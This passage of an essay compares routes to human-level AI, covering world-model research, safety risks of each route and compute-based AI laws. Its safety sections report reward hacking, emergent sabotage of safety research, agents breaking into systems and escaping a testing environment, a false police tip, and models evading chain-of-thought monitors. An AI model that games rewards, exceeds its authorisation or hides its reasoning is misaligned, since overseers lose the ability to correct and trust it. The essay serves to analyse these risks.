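1. **Reading.** They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and trained a second small network to work out from them whether each square was empty, black or white. This second network, called a probe, was wrong about 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Similar probes on an untrained model were wrong about 26%.
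2. **Editing.** They adjusted the activations until the probe read a board on which one square had changed.
3. **Checking.** They compared the model's next moves with the legal moves on the edited board. It made 0.12 mistakes per position on average, against 2.68 if the edit had had no effect.

The edits show that the model uses the board. Reading alone can't show this, because a probe may pick up information that plays no part in the answer. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, which the model could not have learned from examples.

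Linear probes had failed in this study, which suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for this distinction worked, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding vectors to its activations.

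In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, had learned the Othello board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They had trained the models on Othello games, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text gives a model an equally good picture of, say, a kitchen.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A program can choose legal moves using almost no information about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and players may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so a proper test of a world model has to cover moves beyond the next one.

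The team built such a test from taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained models to predict the next direction. The models never saw a map of the street network, which has 4,580 intersections. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time.

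The model's knowledge of the streets was still incoherent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same onward routes open to them, even if they arrived by different routes. The model scored only 10% on a test of whether it treated such pairs alike. The team also trained a model on random walks through the city and reconstructed the map that its directions implied. Its streets pointed in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Directions from the real map, with errors added at the same rate as the model's, gave a much more accurate reconstruction, so occasional slips weren't the cause.

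The team then forced detours on the models by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

If each turn has a 1% chance of being a detour, a 35-turn journey has only a 30% chance of including one. The first model's fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single unexpected turn was often enough to get it lost.

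The second model coped far better, even though its map was incoherent and it scored only 50% on the consistency test. So a model can fail a strict test of coherence and still handle most surprises. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The second model was larger than the first, but a third model as large as the second, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, was as fragile as the first. The more likely reason is that the second model was trained on random walks, which covered many places a sensible driver wouldn't visit.

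The same pattern appeared in Othello. A model trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, though it also had far fewer games to learn from. Human writing is probably somewhere in between, since it records many mistakes but mostly describes sensible behaviour. Reinforcement learning may help here, because it also trains language models on situations their own mistakes have created.

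### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to many other problems.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned this force. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it briefly to output the force on each planet.

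The results were poor. A program that searched for the formula behind the model's answers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the answers of a simple method that was given the true positions, speeds and masses, so the task was possible.

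The team found a milder version of this in Othello. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawings often had mistakes but still implied the right legal moves, as if the models had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. This partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. A network first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, against 75% for a network without that training.

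The orbit model failed partly because of its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. It had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and learned this only roughly, so it couldn't work out distances reliably. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model learned to correct small errors. Their network then learned Kepler's ellipses, and a probe could recover an orbit's size and shape from it almost perfectly.

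The network represented Newton's forces accurately only when they also restricted it to the last two positions. Two are enough under Newton's laws, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If a planet moves from 10 to 11 along one axis and gravity shifts it by −0.2, its next position is 11 + 1 − 0.2 = 11.8. A network given only two positions can't trace an ellipse, so it has to calculate gravity's pull to predict the next one.

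This shows that an ordinary network can learn the deeper law. But the network with the longer memory, which is closer to how language models work, predicted orbits more accurately even though it learned ellipses instead of that law. This is evidence against the strong version of the compression argument, which holds that lower error always means deeper understanding. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

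### How much carries over to large models

The orbit, Othello and taxi models were all small, and each was trained on a single kind of data. Chinchilla has about 640 times as many parameters as the orbit model. A large language model has far more capacity, and its training data contains Newton's law many times, so it needs to recognise when the law applies rather than discover gravity from orbits.

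There is little direct evidence on large models, and most of it is old. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one answer. Two descriptions that leave the same seatings possible should also allow the same further clues, but GPT-4 scored only 21% on a test of whether it followed this rule.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them. They asked for the force at the other positions without saying what the numbers represented. The problem can be solved by noticing that the force multiplied by the square of the planet's distance from the sun is constant. Most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and today's models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence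 about what a 2026 model would do, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

### Why a general agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, which an outsider can recover from its choices. The design of the agent doesn't matter. The proof assumes that:

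- the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal;
- for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 45% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 50% of the time.

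The model consists of transition probabilities, each of which is the chance *P* that an action in one state leads to another particular state. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to recover that number from the robot's behaviour:

1. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. If it turns left first, the key must then work at most *r* times in ten tries. If it turns right first, the key must work more than *r* times.
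2. The robot can't change how often the key works, so it does best by choosing the likelier result. Its first turn reveals the choice.
3. The observer repeats this for different values of *r* and notes where the robot switches.

| r | Key works at most r times | Key works more than r times | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
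| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches at 7 only if the key's success rate is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 tries, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less capable agent switches less precisely. If δ is 0.4, the robot may take the worse option whenever it is at least 60% as good, so it might still turn right at *r* = 7.

Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a full model, with an error for each probability of at most

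√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten tries has 21 steps, one for the first turn and two for each try (reaching the door and getting the required result). When δ = 0.1, the error for the key is at most 0.15 for goals of 21 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps.

The theorem is less surprising than its title suggests, because the goals in the proof amount to bets on the transition probabilities, and an agent that bets well on all of them must have those probabilities stored somewhere. The theorem still rules out an agent becoming general without learning how its environment works.

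It doesn't favour either side of the dispute, though. LeCun could cite it as proof that world models are necessary, and supporters of scaling could reply that a capable enough language model would then already have one, whatever data it was trained on.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit language models badly, since the models usually choose tokens partly at random and observe only part of their surroundings. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both kinds of agent. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

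### Rare events, short-sighted agents and changed environments

The recovered model can be badly wrong about rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 201 steps could still have an error of 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. The agent might therefore in effect treat the accident as impossible.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that considers only the next result, choosing between a key that works 70% of the time and one that works 40% of the time, only has to identify the better key. It would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. A language model straight after pretraining predicts text and doesn't pursue goals of its own, so the theorem is more relevant to models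 that developers have trained to finish long tasks. Even for these models, it shows only that the information is present in their behaviour, not that they use it to plan.

No realistic agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if goals can be long enough, a simple class of imperfect agents will fall short of any fixed standard of success on some goal. They therefore check one transition at a time. An agent might know exactly what happens when it logs in to a website but be wrong about pages it never visits, and those errors would not affect its work. The check compares the agent's implied probability with the true one, so it can be used only where the tester already knows the true probability.

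It may still be possible to recover an agent's world model when the agent is better at some goals than others. In a small simulation with 20 states, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and the models recovered from those agents were still accurate on average.

The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment, but a changed environment can require more causal knowledge. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has seen, and these are the success rates they imply:

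| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would recommend B under the first model and A under the second. No amount of data on ordinary patients can show which model is right. A JEPA trained on video has this problem as much as a language model does, and solving it in either case requires data in which somebody has changed the relevant variable, or reliable knowledge of the mechanism.

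### Tests that would divide the camps

Researchers could repeat the Othello editing experiment on a large language model reading an ordinary story. If the story says a house key is in a drawer, they could change the model's activations so that a probe indicates the key is in a coat. If the model represents the scene coherently, every related answer should change, including where the owner looks for the key and whether leaving without the coat means being locked out. If only the answer to "Where is the key?" changes, the model has stored the key's location without connecting it to the rest of the scene.

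A simulator with altered physics would test LeCun's view more directly. Researchers could make gravity weaken with the cube of distance, give a language model and a world model trained on video the same number of trials, and then set both a task that neither had practised, such as putting a probe into orbit around a moving planet. If the language model found the new law and used it as quickly as a trained person, that would be strong evidence that text can teach a system how to understand a physical world. If it kept applying ordinary gravity while the video model adapted, LeCun's case would be much stronger. Testing whether the models could predict the next position would not be enough, since the orbit models did that almost perfectly without learning the force.

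Language models have already passed a limited test of planning in unfamiliar surroundings, the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In Zeng and colleagues' system, models wrote programs that encode the rules of the games. These programs are explicit world models, though they are stored in files rather than in the models' weights. The two camps would need to agree in advance whether such files count as a language model's world model. If they do, LeCun's claim that language models can't foresee the results of their actions is hard to defend.

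But those games have exact rules and small grids. In a harder test, researchers would send a robot with only a camera to fetch an object from a building it had never seen, and lock a door on its route halfway through. They could compare how often robots controlled by language models and by world models found another way, and how many wrong turns they took.

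## How the route changes the risks

Two systems could match human abilities equally well and still pose very different risks. The route affects where a system's goals come from and whether people can follow its reasoning. It also affects how much warning people get before a dangerous ability emerges, how many groups could build the system, and how directly the system acts on the physical world.

### Goals learned from human writing

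Marblestone thinks the field may have "dodged a bullet" by building language models first. A model that learns to continue human writing picks up the values in that writing along with the facts. He told Transformer that these values mostly average out to something fairly normal, which developers can then "tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learned only from rewards would not start with those values.

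Byrnes explains the difference in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). During pretraining, each example of what people write in a situation makes the model more likely to write the same thing. A mind without social instincts that sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what queueing leads to, but joins the queue only if it already wants ice cream. A machine driven purely by rewards could likewise learn exactly how people respond to kindness without coming to value kindness.

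Byrnes also gives a made-up example of how much of a model's skill comes from imitation. An untrained network might write a correct proof of a hard theorem with a probability of 10^−50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and training with verifiable rewards to 30%. On these numbers, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, so most of the model's habits should still be human ones. But the later training could matter a great deal for safety, because it teaches the model which habits are rewarded.

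### Reward hacking

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

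As one remedy, OpenAI suggested having agents imitate people, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish. Pretraining on text does something similar, which supports Marblestone's view. However, developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. A programming model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can write code that works only on those tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the problem as systemic, partly because language models can reason about how people will evaluate them.

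Cheating can also lead to wider misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model some ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others. If so, human text gives a model bad characters to imitate as well as good ones.

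Byrnes describes the same danger as a problem of selection. A pretrained model produces some decent behaviour, some behaviour that looks decent but would change if the opportunity arose, and a lot that is erratic. These proportions come from a sketch rather than measurements. Human ratings remove most of the erratic behaviour but can't separate the other two kinds, because they look alike. Verifiable rewards then favour whatever succeeds, including deception. Byrnes thinks language models are generally not scheming yet, but he expects the balance to get worse as developers select harder for results.

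Events in 2026 strengthened this worry. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days breaking into systems belonging to the AI hosting company Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself. It also lists cases in which Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. The agents went beyond what people had authorised, but these incidents don't establish whether training that rewarded cheating was the cause.

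Reward hacking may be partly preventable. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the directions in which training shifts a model's weights. The direction stays fairly constant in runs without reward hacking but turns sharply in runs with it. Developers could therefore watch for the turn or constrain training to the earlier direction, though they would need a stretch of training that they already trust.

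Marblestone's argument therefore fits language models before heavy reinforcement learning better than after it. It still favours them over systems trained only on a reward. Ineffable Intelligence plans to use no human data, so its designers would have to get the reward right without human examples. Designers of brain-like AI would also have to get the reward right. Marblestone suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the brain's abilities come more from its reward functions than from its architecture. If he is right, engineers would have to reproduce the rewards that make people care about one another, and Byrnes, who works on this, says nobody knows how to write them in code. A whole-brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying a person's motives, but it would also copy the person's faults.

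### Guardrails for planners

LeCun proposes to build safety into the way a world-model system searches for actions. Engineers can add what he calls guardrail objectives, which count against any plan that the model predicts will cause harm:

total cost = cost for the task + λ × cost for predicted harm

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room. The short way takes 10 seconds and has a 2% chance of hitting somebody, while the long way takes 14 seconds and has no chance of hitting anybody. The robot chooses the way with the lower total, which is the task cost (the time in seconds) plus λ times the harm cost (the chance of a collision). With λ = 100, the total is 12 for the short way and 14 for the long way, so the robot goes the short way. With λ = 1,000, the totals are 30 and 14, so it goes the long way.

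An advantage of this design is that the guardrail applies to every plan, whatever the user asks for. Engineers can also adjust it without retraining the world model. A language model's good behaviour, by contrast, depends on learned tendencies spread throughout its weights, and users keep finding wordings that get around them.

But people must specify the guardrail correctly, and choosing λ is the easiest part of that. A rule against touching people would stop the robot from catching someone who falls. The system must also detect harm in its predictions, which a JEPA makes in codes that people can't read. Searching for the plan with the best score also favours plans whose dangers the model underestimates. If the planner compares 800 plans and the model wrongly rates one dangerous plan as fast and harmless, the planner will probably choose it.

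Byrnes objects more generally to goals written in code, because machines satisfy them literally. One program that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it would never lose. LeCun's supporters could instead train a network on examples to recognise harm, but the guardrail would then be only as reliable as that network. Guardrails therefore look most promising for dangers that engineers can measure, such as the force of a robot's grip, and much less promising for fraud or manipulation.

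### Reasoning that people can read

Another safety advantage of language models is that they work through hard problems in words. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and block an agent that is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity and accepts that some misbehaviour will escape notice. A model can do short steps without writing them down, and its text may leave out what decided the answer. Monitoring should work best on long, complicated plans, which are harder to carry out without writing out the steps.

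Further training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Verifiable rewards usually depend only on the final result, so nothing keeps the reasoning in plain English if a private shorthand works equally well. Rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning could be worse, because it may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. More capable models can also complete more of a task without writing out any reasoning.

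Developers may have a reason to build models that don't reason in words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. If a model instead passed 4,000 of its internal numbers directly to the next step, at 16 bits each, it would pass on 64,000 bits. This might be more efficient, but people couldn't read the reasoning. JEPA planners already use internal numbers like these, though people can inspect the goals they give the planners. Learning only from rewards would give a system little incentive to reason in human language.

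The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing (*Technical primer*, 2026). In May 2026, AISI researchers drew on 25 interviews with experts to warn that AI could become harder to oversee (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*). They then tracked the relevant properties in tests of new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

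As models become less legible, it could also become harder to tell whether other safety work is making them safer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, and that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

Language models have become more capable in public over several years, but Byrnes expects the dangerous system to appear with almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a small group going from an obscure prototype to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in almost every field. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in ability.) He thinks this would take two years at most, and that a single training run might be enough.

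His first premise is that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and nobody has discovered. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome is too small to contain a very elaborate design. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Sceptics reply that if such a method existed, somebody would already have found it, because it would earn so much money. Byrnes answers that useful ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. But the mathematical results of 2026 count against his other expectation that language models would remain ordinary productivity tools, like a code editor. If models that can do serious research come first, powerful AI will already exist when a new method arrives, and people will be watching for the next advance.

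The next premise is that the new method would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, or at least that training would take at most a thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations. At 2 × 10^22 operations, ten high-end chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would finish in about two months. Byrnes bases his guess on his understanding of what the brain computes, which nobody can yet check.

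Ryan Greenblatt argued in a reply to Byrnes's essay that the earliest working version would be inefficient. He expects that at least a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, a company would use a large cluster to train a cruder system that could automate much of AI research. This seems likely if the method improves in stages, as the transformer did, because companies already own huge numbers of chips and would try any promising idea on them.

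Byrnes's final premise is that going from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little work. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on language models. Language models reach a useful level early by copying people. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so by the time it could do anything a language model couldn't, its builders would have solved most of the problem. They could then make it larger and faster and run many copies. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but little more to go far beyond it.

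Greenblatt's objection to the comparison is partly about compute. He estimates that AlphaZero-style systems improved at Go by two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. On that basis, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects slower gains in general AI, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the whole gain of 5.5 standard deviations, it would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. A developer who reached the skilled level with ten chips would then need almost 400,000, or a far longer run.

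He also thinks developers would combine the new method with imitation, or with language models, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When a thoughtful person hears something they don't understand, they ask what it means, and a habit of repeating it would get in the way of learning. But evolution gives some reason to expect gradual progress. It works through small changes that mostly have to be useful on their own, so the brain's method probably has several parts that each bring some benefit. Engineers who found only some of these parts might build an AI that was expensive, or no better than an unskilled worker, which would give other people time to notice.

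Someone who gave each of the three premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole scenario a 12.5% chance. That is still a serious risk, because Byrnes expects such a system to be indifferent to human life unless somebody first solves the problem of its goals. The scenario is also hard to rule out by observation, because the method would look unimportant until shortly before it became dangerous. The absence of an impressive prototype is therefore weak evidence for or against it.

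### A costly first system

Language models could give much more warning. Today's best models get part of their ability from long and expensive reasoning, so the first model to match people might be so expensive that its owner could run only a few copies, as Ord has calculated. If it cost $10,000 an hour and the price fell tenfold every year, it would take three years to reach $10. During that time, governments could test the system and employers could prepare, while most criminals could not afford it.

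The warning period could be much shorter if the company used those few copies for AI research. One good idea for cutting the cost of running a model might be worth thousands of hours at $10,000 an hour, and each saving would let the company run more copies. Outsiders might not see much of this, because the company would have little reason to sell access to a system it needed for its own research.

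Continual learning would also weaken the warning that pre-release tests provide. Developers run these tests on the assumption that a model's abilities will stay roughly the same after release. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Safety tests of such a system would go out of date, and the system's owner would have to repeat them for as long as it was in use.

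### Who could build it and what it could reach

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable language models, but open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in one company's model may therefore soon be available to anyone with enough hardware. Small research groups can already train modest world models, as Bai's one-person reproduction of LeWorldModel showed, though a version that could run a household robot would probably need far more data and money. If Byrnes is right about compute, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train superintelligence once the method is known.

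World models are the route aimed most directly at physical action. V-JEPA 2 needed almost five minutes of planning to move a cup, so the danger is not immediate, but a mistake by a faster robot could injure someone before anyone could intervene. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need hardly any special research on robotics, because a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. He also thinks it could soon keep power stations and chip factories running without people. An AI that no longer depended on people for electricity would have one less reason not to kill them.

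Language models act mostly through computers, but they can still cause harm offline. In one incident that O'Keefe and Winter list, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

### Scientist AI

Bengio wants developers to choose a route based on its safety. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a design introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The design's core is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two measures to stop the Predictor from developing goals of its own.

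The first concerns the data, which developers sort into established facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, and communication acts, which record who said something and where. If a politician claims that a policy will create jobs, the data records only that the politician said so. The Predictor has to explain why people say things rather than imitate how they talk, so it shouldn't pick up their ambitions or habit of flattery.

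Second, the training signal never depends on what happens after a prediction. A footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup could make the prediction come true by playing badly for Brazil. Training doesn't reward the Predictor for steering events in this way, because it only compares the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed set of data.

Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program asks the Predictor about the consequences:

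added risk = P(harm if the answer is released) − P(harm if it is withheld)

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the added risk would be 29 percentage points, and the program would refuse to answer.

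In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), showing that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to emerge under certain assumptions about training. To do damage, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that. Bengio argued earlier, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

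Rarity alone is not very reassuring, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The safety case therefore depends on training that does not push at all towards coordinated errors, and developers could create such a push without meaning to. For example, if a company trained ten versions and kept the one that customers liked best, the consequences of the versions' predictions would affect which version it kept. LawZero accepts that its assumptions need experimental testing.

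Customers also mostly want agents, and anyone can turn a predictor into one with a program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries it out. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the design can be extended to capable agents without losing its guarantees. People would write the agent's goal in code that auditors can read, which is better than having it hidden in a network's weights. But they would still have to choose the right goal and define harm correctly, as with LeCun's guardrails.

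Critics cited in Wiblin's summary doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as it is in theory. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the design need not cost more and might even be more capable. No one can settle this until someone trains a large version. A Scientist AI could be useful even before it catches up, because a weaker but honest predictor could check the plans of other companies' agents. Bengio also proposes using it to design more capable AI. He thinks it is absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors, since any hidden goals could influence the design.

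### The routes compared

The entries for routes that nobody has yet taken to human level are forecasts.

| Route | Source of goals | Can people follow its reasoning? | Likely warning | Who could build it | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Human writing, then ratings and rewards | Often, but less than before | Years of public progress | A few companies | Mostly through computers |
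| World models | Objectives set by engineers | Goals yes, predictions no | Probably gradual | Small groups at first, companies at scale | Direct, through robots |
| Learning from experience | Rewards | Hardly | Short if simulators are enough | Well-funded companies | Depends on where it learns |
| Symbolic structure | Mostly the language model's | The formal steps | Similar to language models | Similar to language models | Mostly through computers |
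| Brain-like AI | Hand-written rewards | Hardly | Up to two years, on Byrnes's view | Tens of thousands of groups, on Byrnes's view | Could learn to use robots quickly |
| Automated research | Depends on the design it finds | Depends on the design | Shorter as research speeds up | Leading laboratories first | Depends on the design |
| Scientist AI | None intended in the Predictor | Partly, through its probabilities | Probably gradual | Companies, if the cost is similar | None without added software |

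## Which routes rules based on computing power can see

Some of the routes that would give the least warning might also need the least computation. This is awkward for governments, because the main laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models and companies they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

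### Why governments chose training compute

When governments began to write these rules in 2023, they needed a way to pick out the few models that might be dangerous from thousands of harmless ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute to do this. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing either the model or its data. Compute is also a hard measure to cheat, because a developer could make a model score badly on a test to avoid regulation, but training the same design with less compute produces a weaker model.

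Cost also rises with compute. At 2024 prices, renting the chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, so a threshold in that range leaves out universities and most small companies.

The most important reason for basing rules on compute was that it seemed to track risk. More compute gives a lower loss, a lower loss usually means a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk. For illustration, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

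### The laws as they stand

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

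According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the total should include computing used for anything that improves the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^24 to write synthetic text and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act's strictest rules apply, although pretraining alone is well below the threshold.

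Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more. That reason no longer holds. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on its 2025 model Grok 4, as Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

Other companies can also modify a model after its release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could spend another 9 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning without taking on the original developer's duties. This allowance is large given the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, in which improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute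 would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about each new model above that threshold and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

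SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Both take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends all three states' focus on transparency, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed technical rules.

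Even when a law covers a company, the state may not learn of its accidents. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is generally reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a lower compute threshold would probably not have made the break-in reportable.

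### More computation after release

Ord analyses how these rules are affected when developers improve AI by using more computing power for inference. The effect depends on whether they use it to run released models or to train new ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pretraining to an employee's schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for each task. A company pays for the schooling once but for the extra time on every task.

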